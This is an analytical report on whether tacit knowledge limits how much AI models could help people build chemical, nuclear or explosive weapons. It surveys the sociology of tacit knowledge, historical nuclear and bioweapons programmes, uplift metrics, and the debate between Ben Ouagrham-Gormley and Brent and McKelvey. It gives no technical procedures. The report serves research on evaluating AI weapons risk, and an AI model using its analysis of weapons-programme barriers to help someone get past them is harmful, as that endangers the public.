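# Whether tacit knowledge limits AI uplift equally for chemical, nuclear and explosive threats

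## What tacit knowledge and AI uplift mean

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not fully put into words, and perhaps cannot. Explicit knowledge is whatever people can write down, store and pass on without personal contact. The distinction comes from the philosophy and sociology of science. Weapons programmes have depended on skills that are hard to learn from documents, and many safety assessments of AI models assume that the need for these skills limits how much a model could help a would-be attacker.

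A large language model can explain most of what has been published. What knowledge can it not convey, and is that gap the same for chemical, nuclear and explosive threats? Developers have to assume some answer when they decide what to test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts biological and chemical weapons in one category and uses biological tests as indicators for both. It puts nuclear and radiological threats in a separate category that needs more research, and it has no category for conventional explosives.

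### Polanyi, Collins and three kinds of know-how

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy in mid-20th-century Britain, gave the best-known description of tacit knowledge: "we can know more than we can tell." Most people can pick out a familiar face among thousands or ride a bicycle, but cannot explain how they do it. Dennis (2013) explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Polanyi also had a political purpose. He feared that states would take over the planning of science, and if research depended on knowledge too personal for officials to possess, only working scientists could direct it. Historians and sociologists now use the concept to study how techniques move from one place to another.

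Writers on weapons often use the definitions of Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007). Under these definitions, explicit knowledge can be passed on by "impersonal means", such as documents and computer files, but tacit knowledge can't be passed on effectively that way.

The sociologist Harry Collins came to the subject of tacit knowledge by studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, which seemed to him more like learning a language than collecting information. He divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. One of these, relational tacit knowledge, is know-how that someone could write down but usually has not. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins describes it as tacit "for no deep reason", because an expert may be keeping a secret or may not realise what the learner needs to hear. In *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit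 Knowledge and Its Varieties*, Henry gives the example of a doctor who is running late and fails to notice that a patient is annoyed. A little more attention, or a word from the patient, would have made the annoyance explicit.

Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in the body and senses and gained through practice. Its limits come from human biology. Henry imagines a rash that depends on tiny changes in skin temperature and antibody levels. The patient cannot report when the rash started because nobody can feel such changes, though an instrument could record them.

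Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a team or community and consists largely of judgements that depend on social context. In Henry's example, a written procedure for diagnosing rashes depends on a doctor who can already tell a rash from a burn or a bruise, and on a patient who thinks the rash is bad enough to seek help, a judgement that varies between cultures. Collins gives the example of a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but people still judge how much a loaf can vary and be acceptable.

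Collins holds that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that collective knowledge will remain tacit "as far as we can foresee". An engineer could write down the equations for balancing a bicycle, and a robot could use them, but a person who had studied them would still fall off. Making somatic knowledge explicit may therefore help a machine that acts more than it helps a person who reads.

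Language models will probably affect the three kinds of tacit knowledge differently. Relational knowledge seems the easiest for them to put into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes models that studied experts' behaviour, worked out the unspoken steps behind their decisions and explained them in plain language to novices. However, those models had a record of expert behaviour to learn from. Where practitioners have left little record, a model has to guess from related work and may make mistakes that a novice cannot spot.

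Somatic skill takes practice, even with a model's help. A beginner can use a model to learn what to practise and to interpret mistakes, which may shorten the learning.

Scientists decide which papers to take seriously partly through conversation in small, closed groups of experts. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) argues, according to its summary, that language models cannot currently reach that conversation. Collins and Thorne attribute much of the models' apparent progress to humans writing down more of what they used to say aloud. If they are right, how much collective knowledge the models still lack depends on how closed a community is and how much it writes, and there is no reason to expect chemists, nuclear engineers and explosives specialists to be alike in those respects.

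Philosophers also debate whether models have tacit knowledge of their own. Budding argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) that they can, in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, which defines tacit knowledge by the internal structure behind a system's behaviour. A model with such knowledge might still be unable to pass a manual skill to a reader, so users could face a real barrier.

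In practice, the kinds of tacit knowledge are hard to tell apart. Collins notes that they mostly occur together and feel the same to learners, who need contact with someone who has the knowledge, whichever kind they lack. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) use "weak" and "communal" for roughly what Collins calls relational and collective tacit knowledge, and prefer to rank skills by how long they take to learn.

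### The cyclotron

The cyclotron, an early machine for accelerating atomic particles, shows that published knowledge can fall short. E. O. Lawrence invented it at Berkeley, and his group published many papers about it. Other laboratories could read these papers and Lawrence's Nobel Prize lecture, but often still could not build a working machine. Dennis reports that only people who had already built a cyclotron could build another elsewhere. Even Merle Tuve, one of the outstanding experimental physicists of the 1930s, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure that his planned cyclotron at the Carnegie Institution in Washington worked.

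The graduate probably brought a mixture of practised skill and details that the Berkeley group never thought to print. Collins says that much of what his laser builders needed was relational, and the same could well be true here. How much of it was relational affects what one should expect from AI. A language model trained only on the Berkeley papers would have explained the work more clearly than the papers did, but it would have had most of the same gaps. If Lawrence's students had kept long written records of every failure, a model with access to those records could have filled many of those gaps.

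Know-how can also be built into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine and train their staff to use it. Companies can also buy particle accelerators. Historical evidence about tacit knowledge can therefore go out of date. A skill whose absence held back a laboratory in 1935 may be built into a commercial instrument today, and this change may have come much faster in some fields than in others.

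### Uplift compared with what, and for whom

Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with an AI model over what the same person could do with other public tools. A model that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as a ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

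A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 5 means people perform five times as well with AI. If some people succeed with AI and nobody succeeds without it, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has created a new capability.

They also want every study to include a third group, in which the AI works alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of people complete a task without AI, 30% complete it with AI, and the AI alone completes it 60% of the time. Uplift is 3, the ratio of 30% to 10%. But people with AI do only half as well as the AI alone, so the human is the weak part of the combination, which a study with only the first two groups would not show.

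Vaccaro and colleagues like the ratio because it has no units and so allows comparison between domains. Such a comparison also needs the underlying success rates, because very different situations can give the same ratio. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 20% to 100% both give a ratio of 5.

The baseline, meaning the tools that the comparison group may use, differs between organisations. OpenAI's baseline for its main biological and chemical threshold is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for one of the thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Help that a 2023 chatbot could give would count as uplift against the first baseline but not against the second. Organisations also use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials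 in AI Evaluation* (2026) records that the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, that the UK AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and that OpenAI has used it for improvements between versions of a model.

A finding of uplift also depends on who is using the model. OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives the example of an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Anthropic has another threshold for well-funded teams that include recent PhDs but no world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. A novice may lack both hands-on skill and unwritten tips, while a trained team may have both and lack only a specialist's judgement. The same model could therefore help one group a great deal and the other hardly at all. According to the *International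 AI Safety Report 2026*, experts still disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled people more efficient or enables novices.

The effect of AI help also depends on its form. Text assistance is advice that a person must carry out, so the person still needs any manual skill involved. An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps itself, using software or connected equipment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that agents can now operate specialised biological software and laboratory equipment. If an agent does a step properly and the user has the equipment, the user's lack of skill at that step no longer matters. A model can reach OpenAI's highest biological and chemical threshold either by helping an expert to create a dangerous new threat or by completing the whole technical cycle through connected equipment, without human intervention. A trial of text assistance alone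 provides little evidence about the second possibility.

### The domains and their obstacles

Safety researchers group these threats under the abbreviation CBRNe, which stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive. Chemical weapons use toxic chemicals to cause harm. Nuclear weapons release energy from atomic nuclei and require materials that are hard to produce. Explosive threats involve conventional explosives, which are also used in mining and demolition.

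Biology is useful here mainly as a comparison, because researchers have run most of the hands-on trials there. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a trial in which volunteers worked through a test protocol, and concludes that describing in detail how people use an AI system teaches more than a yes-or-no statistical test. Vaccaro and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and ask for trials large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Chemical evaluations have received less attention than biological ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In both fields, the law and the risk of spreading dangerous information lead researchers to use proxy tasks, which are harmless tasks that need skills like those of concern. A result from such a task in biology is evidence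 about some laboratory skills, but it may not hold for chemistry, and nuclear and explosives work differ from biology even more.

Know-how is also only one of the obstacles in a weapons project. Dennis begins with a list of what a state needs for a nuclear weapon, which mixes physicists, special materials, processing plants, money and institutions able to manage a large construction project. Such lists are clearer when sorted into know-how, materials (including equipment) and organisation, meaning the funding, staff and management that keep a project going. Organisation is different from collective tacit knowledge, though the two are easy to confuse. A team can lose its funding but keep its shared know-how. A rich institution can hire a hundred specialists who have no shared know-how because they have never worked together.

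The obstacles affect one another. Carrigan treats the spread of expertise and the spread of nuclear materials as separate problems, but warns that cutting off the supply of materials is not enough, because people with the right knowledge can make more.

Uplift depends most on which obstacle is the binding constraint, meaning the one that decides whether a project succeeds, so that easing the others changes little. If the binding constraint is material, a model could supply a great deal of know-how and barely change the outcome. Similarly, a programme that failed for lack of money is poor evidence that tacit knowledge stopped it. Tuve's cyclotron isolates the role of tacit knowledge fairly well, because he already had an established laboratory and a command of the physics and still chose to bring in someone with experience. It is much harder to say how much of the delay came from tacit knowledge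 in a weapons programme that was short of skilled people, material and money all at once.

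## The case that know-how is a strong barrier to weapons programmes

Some scholars of past weapons programmes think a lack of know-how held those programmes back more than any shortage of information or equipment. If they are right, a language model mostly offers a would-be weapon maker information of the kind earlier programmes already had. Their evidence comes mainly from nuclear laboratories and state biological weapons programmes, and much of it predates language models.

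### The uninvention of nuclear weapons

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that a society could partly uninvent the bomb, perhaps without intending to, although people often say this is impossible.

MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article on their research, that textbook physics will survive anything short of a social catastrophe. But building a weapon also takes skills that physicists have underrated. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, at first expected trouble producing the nuclear material but little trouble turning it into a bomb. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised him not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. The laboratory ended up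 needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

By the 1990s the American weapons laboratories had put much of their understanding into computer programs called codes, which could run to a million lines. Designers at Los Alamos and its sister laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, told MacKenzie and Spinardi emphatically that the codes did not remove the need for human judgement. If anything written down could have replaced an experienced designer, it should have been these codes. The designers had reasons to think highly of their own judgement, but they also knew better than anyone what the codes could do. The United States had a few dozen fully experienced designers at most, and their number was falling fast as they retired.

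Designers acquire this judgement from other designers and from practice. If a generation retires without successors, the judgement is lost. Later makers would still have the textbooks, but they would have to repeat much of the original learning, which MacKenzie and Spinardi call reinvention rather than copying. Nuclear weapons would then have been uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense". Disarmament could cause such a loss of knowledge, and so could a ban on nuclear tests.

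History offers some support, because even well-informed countries were slow to copy the American atomic bomb. A spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the design, and Britain had scientists who had worked on it, yet both countries took longer than the original project. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the Soviet Union also had to produce its nuclear material in a country devastated by war, so a lack of know-how does not explain the whole delay.

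A smaller episode isolates the effect of lost skill better, because the United States was rich, wanted the material and had made it before. In the early 2000s the US government tried to reproduce a specialised material for missile warheads after many of the people with the relevant skills had retired, but ran into technical problems and rising costs. The historian Alex Spelling recounts this in Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of a book on biological weapons.

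Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, later revised the argument. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe tacit knowledge as something that people take with them when they leave, whereas Sims treats it as something that changes as groups deal with one another. Two designers who trained together, for example, might leave much unsaid that they would have to explain to a factory engineer. If Sims is right, a laboratory has no fixed stock of unwritten knowledge to preserve or lose. A change in who works with whom can lead staff to put some things into words, and it can also create new understandings that nobody writes down. The number of experienced designers who remain would then be a poor measure of the barrier.

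More recent work on disarmament puts less weight on know-how. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes a nuclear weapons complex as a large system of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions. A state would have to dismantle that whole system to make disarmament hard to reverse, and the erosion of tacit knowledge is only one part of the process.

### Organisation and continuity in biological programmes

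Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, reached a similar conclusion from different evidence in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015). She did two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan on the former Soviet programme and interviewed scientists from both the Soviet and American programmes. She also examined the smaller programmes of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo. She found that such programmes were slow and expensive and rarely achieved the expected results, however much their sponsors spent.

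She explains this by the conditions under which people learn. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in an earlier article also called *Barriers to bioweapons*, argued that having the right information and expertise does not guarantee success, which also depends on how managers organise the work and on the social environment. The book adds outside influences, such as political priority, money and foreign help. The most important factor is whether these conditions let the same people keep working together on the same problems.

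In one Soviet case, an institute in Russia designed a biological weapon and sent extensive written protocols and samples to a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the plant's staff could not make the weapon from them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, a recent essay in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, that production took five years. Scientists from the original institute had to work beside the plant's staff to fill the gaps in knowledge. Adapting the process to the plant, its staff and the local environment then took three more years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

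The Stepnogorsk staff were professionals with state funding, a proper plant and full documentation, so the case is strong evidence that documents were not enough. It is less clear which kind of tacit knowledge they lacked. The visiting scientists may have supplied relational knowledge, which the protocols could have included. But the three further years suggest that some of the necessary knowledge did not exist anywhere, because nobody had made the weapon in that plant before.

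The American programme had different troubles, including a lack of unified management, repeated reorganisations and low priority. In her reply to the reviewers in Eden and colleagues, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says it also had nobody like Leslie Groves, the director of the Manhattan Project, who kept political leaders informed and funding steady. Projects therefore stopped and started. The Soviet programme began about 20 years earlier and had far more resources, yet by the 1960s it had achieved about as much as the American one. It expanded enormously in its last two decades but still failed to produce the new generation of weapons it was working towards.

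She explains why continuity matters by describing several "reservoirs" of tacit knowledge. One is the individual, who may do something essential without noticing. Another is the team, which creates knowledge that no member fully possesses and that tends to be lost when the team breaks up. This is collective tacit knowledge in Collins's sense. An organisation's culture and division of work also hold knowledge. A project needs all of these reservoirs, so a newcomer who gains access to only one may still fail.

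Secrecy makes every part of this harder. Covert programmes restrict who may talk to whom, and they often choose staff for loyalty over competence. Fear of punishment can also lead staff to fake results, as some Soviet staff did. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore values inspections even when they catch nobody, because the threat of one can interrupt learning by making a covert programme stop work or move.

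Some of this evidence concerns organisation more than know-how. A scientist who fakes a result to avoid punishment may know how to do the experiment. The distinction matters little here for forecasting AI uplift, because better technical advice would not have removed the fear of punishment. It matters more when applying the findings to a small group of friends who trust one another and have no hierarchy to deceive.

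### Warnings about de-skilling

Experts have long predicted de-skilling, meaning that new technology would remove the need for such skills. In the Georgetown essay, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that since the 1980s people have expected this of each innovation, including DNA synthesis, synthetic biology, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and now AI. She thinks they wrongly assume each time that help with one stage of a project will lead to a finished weapon.

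Some of the warnings grew out of synthetic biologists' own aim of making biology easier to engineer. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), who identify five "myths" in the resulting debate in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, describe how policymakers took this aim to mean that people outside professional laboratories, including malicious ones, would soon be able to engineer biology too. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes the awkward position this left the field in. If tacit knowledge still mattered, outsiders posed less of a threat, but synthetic biology had not yet become the engineering discipline its leaders described. The security worries were more serious if the field had succeeded in engineering away the need for tacit knowledge. AI developers face a similar difficulty when they advertise models that can do expert work and also cite the need for expertise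 as a safeguard.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applies her argument to AI. Other analysts, such as Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, think current models already increase the risk of biological weapons, and a common argument is that a model can give step-by-step instructions and help users when something goes wrong. She replies that a user without basic knowledge of the field cannot tell good advice from bad, and she cites experiments in which AI-generated protocols contained critical errors that a non-expert would miss. Even perfect instructions would be explicit knowledge, and would not give the reader laboratory skills or the expertise to adapt a procedure to local conditions. Experts could judge the advice better, but they would still have to test it in a laboratory.

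She also objects to analysts who define tacit knowledge as a collection of tips that somebody could write down. In this report's terms, they treat relational knowledge as if it were all tacit knowledge. George Mason University (2024), introducing a podcast with her, summarises her further point that new tools, including AI, create new problems that users need new kinds of expertise to solve.

The argument about model errors will not last as well as the argument about adapting a procedure to a particular laboratory. Error rates can change with each new model, but however accurate the model is, nobody may know the facts needed to adapt the procedure until someone tries it. Both arguments are about text assistance, and they apply less well to an agent that can run an experiment, observe the result and try again.

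### Possible and plausible threats

Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that governments should not let a scenario shape policy merely because nobody can rule it out. April Arnold has worked on arms control for the US government, and Al Mauroni has 40 years of experience with American military defence against chemical and biological weapons. They complain that imagined AI-enabled attacks dominate the headlines while states develop and use older kinds of weapons.

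Arnold and Mauroni blame a loss of expertise for the weapons debate's reliance on untested hypothetical scenarios. During the Cold War, advisers with technical experience of the weapons guided the debate. After the attacks of September 2001, people from neighbouring or unrelated fields took over much of it. The US government has since closed or shrunk several of the offices that could have challenged such scenarios, and secrecy and the small number of real incidents make it hard for others to do so. Arnold and Mauroni want policymakers to make more use of historical data. They point to a University of Maryland database on attempts by violent non-state groups, which the US government stopped funding in 2024, and suggest that private companies help to pay for it.

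They say the concern about AI may be valid, but they demand a threat assessment that goes beyond proof of concept before hypothetical threats displace existing ones. That rule is sensible for a defence ministry dividing a limited budget. It suits an AI developer less well, because the developer must decide whether to release a model before any incident involving it can enter a database. Their article also does not test whether the need for tacit knowledge is what keeps possible attacks from being plausible, since attackers may also lack material, money or interest.

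### Small groups and lower standards

Most of the historical evidence concerns states that wanted reliable weapons in large numbers. A group that would accept a crude weapon might need less know-how. MacKenzie and Spinardi, who argue that know-how is a strong barrier, concede that nothing in their research rules out a crude nuclear device, built reasonably quickly by people willing to take short cuts, and that South Africa's programme to some extent took this course. Their argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented therefore applies mainly to modern arsenals. It gives much less reason to think that a lack of know-how would prevent a single crude device, for which access to nuclear material may matter more than a designer's judgement.

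Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who has studied failed nuclear programmes, also objects in Eden and colleagues that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book never says clearly when a programme has succeeded. Armies want weapons with precise and predictable effects, so a programme can disappoint an army and still be very dangerous. He cites an accidental release from a Soviet facility in 1979 that, he writes, might have killed tens of thousands of people in different weather. According to the book, the Soviet Union did not begin large-scale tests of the weapon involved until years later.

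She answers that an agent is not a weapon until somebody has produced it, tested it and found a way to deliver it, and that a footnote in the book defines a working weapon as one able to cause mass casualties. By that standard the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, and Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo failed. The definition is reasonable, but it means that her findings support a strong barrier to mass-casualty weapons and offer little evidence about smaller attacks. South Africa counts as a failure even though, as Hymans notes, its programme produced weapons for assassinations, which was its main assignment. She also leaves out a 1984 attack by a religious group in Oregon because it caused only local contamination.

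Small groups are also at a disadvantage because they have fewer specialists and less time, and must hide from the police. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that organisation and management constrained smaller programmes in the same way as large ones. However, the only terrorist group she studied was Aum Shinrikyo, and she told the reviewers that its resources and stable surroundings made it more like a state than most such groups are. Philip Egert, another reviewer, suggests that terrorists also weigh time and effort differently and may decide that such a project is not worthwhile. Hymans, despite his criticisms, calls the idea of a lone terrorist building a genuine weapon of mass destruction in a basement "a complete Hollywood fantasy". Adalja (2015) notes in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's thesis was that large-scale production is most likely in certain settings,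 not that it is impossible.

Her findings may also carry over unevenly to other kinds of weapon. Living organisms change and react to handling, and she says in her reply to the reviewers that this creates challenges that other weapons fields do not have. Chemical, nuclear and explosives projects therefore face only part of the barrier she describes. Any large project could struggle to build a team, keep it together and coordinate its work in secret, but a small project with few stages would have much less difficulty.

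### Past warnings as evidence about AI

The best-known failed warning came from *World at Risk*, the 2008 report of a US commission on weapons of mass destruction. It said that unless the world acted decisively, terrorists would more likely than not use such a weapon somewhere by the end of 2013. No mass-casualty attack of that kind followed. But the warning was conditional, and governments spent heavily on prevention, so its failure does not show how strong the technical barriers were. Few groups may have wanted to try, and the police may have stopped some that did.

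The record on de-skilling is also more mixed than a list of failed predictions would imply. PCR removed the need for a rare skill, but this did not lead to a finished weapon, which requires many other skills. Past experience therefore gives good reason to doubt that making one step easier makes a whole project easy, but much less reason to doubt that individual steps become easier. A technology that helped with many steps at once would be a new case.

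Old programmes can also be poor tests of new technology if they were badly run. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley treats the Soviet failure with genetic engineering as a sign that new techniques do not readily produce new weapons. Alexander Montgomery objects in Eden and colleagues that the Soviet programme had so many problems that he wonders how it produced anything useful. A technique that failed there might have worked in a better-run laboratory. Lynn Eden, who introduced the reviews, asks whether the book's conclusions would hold for CRISPR, which appeared as the book was nearing completion. She says the answer would depend on which skills the tool still required.

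Exaggerated warnings may themselves draw groups to these weapons. Egert recalls that Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that the group had become interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would like governments to publicise the difficulties of making them instead. In her Georgetown essay, she proposes that researchers watch scientists use AI tools in real experiments and record where the scientists get stuck and how they solve the problem.

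## The case that the tacit knowledge barrier is overstated

Several analysts think safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They object to treating many different skills as a single obstacle, and they suspect this makes AI models look safer than they are. Most of them write about biology, so their arguments apply to chemical, nuclear and explosive threats only where the reasoning isn't specific to biology.

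### Breaking tacit knowledge into parts

The fullest version of the argument is *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), from the research organisation RAND. It warns that assessments may create a false sense of security if they count on tacit knowledge to keep the risk low.

Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge, as summarised in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, as knowledge that matters to a technical project and that people cannot easily put into words. Once somebody puts it into words, it stops being tacit. Brent and McKelvey then divide what people call tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and hold that each one can become explicit. They call the things a technical project needs "elements of success" and argue that language models can describe them, so an assessor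 who assumes otherwise will understate the risk.

*Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, in a working version from June 2025, criticised existing benchmarks for overlooking how models help both skilled people and beginners. It called for better benchmarks but said it might already be too late for them. The final version, published that December, is a little less pessimistic, saying that better benchmarks might reduce the risk, though broader measures may still be necessary.

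Brent and McKelvey's evidence about AI comes from conversations with three models from 2024, whose guidance they judged accurate. Models have improved greatly since then, so a current one can probably describe most of what a technical project involves. But *dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that even if a model can diagnose an expert's problem, a layperson may not know what to ask or may lack the skill to follow the advice.

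Some tests of "tacit knowledge" leave this difficulty out. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test the company created with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Its tacit knowledge questions are meant to be obscure to outsiders, who would have to track down a paper's authors or know people in the field. Only people who have tried the procedure know the answers to its troubleshooting questions. Every model in the comparison beat 63%, the score at the 80th percentile of experts with PhDs, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

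A multiple-choice question needs an answer that can be written down, so the test covers relational knowledge and leaves out somatic skill. The scores support Brent and McKelvey's view that models can supply much of what experts leave unsaid, but they are not evidence that a reader could do the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that models can provide "some kinds" of tacit knowledge.

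Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, suggests in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people call this knowledge tacit because they can't hold so many scattered pieces of information in their heads without years of experience to connect them. Models do well on such questions, on his account, because they can. If he is right, part of the barrier was a limit of human memory, and that part no longer holds back anyone with a good model. His explanation suits diagnosis better than manual work, where the difficulty isn't a shortage of facts.

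*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), an economics paper, holds that no set of instructions can be complete, because people need tacit knowledge to interpret and adapt them. However, the paper calls trial and error an inefficient substitute for a mentor, which suggests that people can still learn without one. Dennis takes a similar view of nuclear programmes. He thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge causes more early failures, higher costs and longer delays, and calls it a "show slower" rather than a show stopper.

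Some judgements also come from conversations within closed groups of experts. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe gravitational wave physicists who decided to ignore a fringe paper largely because of such conversations. Language models can sometimes obtain this kind of knowledge. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* mentions studies in which models talk with employees to collect information scattered across an organisation, though a secretive community would not cooperate as those employees do.

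### What one success can show

Brent and McKelvey also cite a case from outside biology, in which a Norwegian attacker made explosives without formal scientific training. The case shows that this kind of work is possible without formal training, but not how often untrained people would succeed.

Suppose that either one untrained person in two succeeds or one in 500 does (both numbers are invented). In either case, a researcher could find a single success and study it closely, but most of the people who failed or gave up would leave no record. The two cases call for very different policies, and the researcher couldn't tell which was true without knowing how many people had failed.

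The shortage of cases is equally a problem for the claim that the barrier is strong. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. That makes it hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge or something else stops people.

Applying an explosives case to biology requires a further inference. Brent and McKelvey justify it by comparing how complex the work is in the two fields, but complexity is a poor measure of tacit knowledge. A complicated tax return has many steps but needs almost no unwritten skill, whereas whistling is a single action that few people could learn from a book. It would be fairer to compare how much of each field's know-how is already written down and how easily a beginner can tell that something has gone wrong.

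### Skills learned in weeks and skills learned in years

Jia and colleagues at SecureBio argue more narrowly. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but say that "tacit knowledge" has come to mean everything from using basic laboratory tools to diagnosing undocumented failures, and that grouping all these skills together makes the barrier look higher than it is.

They arrange the skills by how long people take to learn them. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision, or within weeks alone. Learning to carry out a whole procedure reliably and recognise common faults takes weeks to months. Learning to adjust a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose new kinds of failure takes years.

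This scale does not correspond to Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge. A somatic skill may take a week to learn, while relational knowledge that an expert could in principle write down may take a newcomer years to acquire. Jia and colleagues also think collective knowledge can in principle fall under the other two kinds, whereas Collins expects it to remain tacit.

Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that US institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 to show that basic skills are common. About 7,500 students, some still in high school, also compete each year in iGEM, a contest in engineering biological systems. Jia and colleagues add that training material is easy to find and that many procedures tolerate some error.

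These figures are good evidence that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but weaker evidence about a person working alone, because most of those students had teachers, working equipment and colleagues who could spot a mistake. The figures also count only graduates, so they leave out everyone who dropped out.

In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay from the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera writes that even the basic skills are hard. She compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn as apprentices, and says students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get a simple liquid-handling task right. A reader with laboratory experience commented that this was a slight exaggeration and that basic coordination and training are enough for most such work.

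Olvera's figure and SecureBio's estimate are closer than they look, because a student can make 50 attempts in a few days if each one takes a few minutes. The larger disagreement is about how much the basic skills matter.

Jia and colleagues focus on which skills a dangerous outcome requires. Experts may spend years acquiring judgement that improves a result, but a poorer result might still do harm. The skills needed therefore depend on what counts as success. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts only weapons able to cause mass casualties, and a lower standard would require fewer of the difficult skills.

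Outsiders can't easily check who is right, because a detailed public account of the necessary skills would be dangerous. SecureBio's learning times also come from biology laboratories, so chemists, nuclear engineers and explosives specialists would each have to draw up their own scale, and the skills that matter could fall at different points on each.

### How PCR became routine

A skill that takes years to learn today may take less time later. PCR, the earlier example of know-how built into equipment, shows how this can happen. According to Helm and Zawilak's *Polymerase Chain Reaction (PCR)*, Kary Mullis had the idea in the early 1980s while working at Cetus, a Californian biotechnology company. He and his colleagues published the first study to mention it in 1985.

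Early users of PCR had good reason to depend on a technician with "golden hands". In *Overview of International PCR Standardization Efforts*, Bockstahler of the US Food and Drug Administration explained that results could easily differ because many variables affected the method and each laboratory had its own modifications. Contamination could also cause false positives. Bockstahler wanted standard procedures to make the results reliable.

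Standard procedures and commercial machines later reduced the skill technicians needed for PCR, but it did not become easy everywhere. Jordan and Lynch (1998), in *The dissemination, standardization and routinization of a molecular biological technique*, traced its use in science, medicine, industry and criminal forensics, and interviewed scientists, managers, technicians and forensic staff. More than a decade after the first PCR paper, they found that PCR was a stable product with standard uses in many settings but also an "often problematic procedure". How well it worked depended on local materials and organisation, and a laboratory with the right machine could still need people who understood the process inside it.

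PCR also had a large legitimate market, which gave companies a reason to spend money on simplifying it. They have no such reason to simplify a step that only a weapon maker needs. Commercial equipment is therefore likely to reduce the need for general skills much faster than the need for specialised ones, and to lower the barrier most in fields where weapons work overlaps heavily with ordinary industry. It also helps only people who have it, so the obstacle can shift from learning the skill to getting the equipment.

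Olvera writes that today's automated laboratories serve particular projects, and that experts have to recalibrate the machines for each new kind of work. Automation therefore still requires know-how, but the expert supplies it in advance. She expects this to change, and even the most sceptical biosecurity experts she interviewed thought that general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI, could eventually make expertise much easier to transfer.

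### Combining the parts

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's Georgetown essay, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, is the closest thing to a published rebuttal of Brent and McKelvey. She does not name them, but she objects to treating tacit knowledge as tips that can be written down, and that objection applies to their approach. Brent and McKelvey do not appear to have published a reply.

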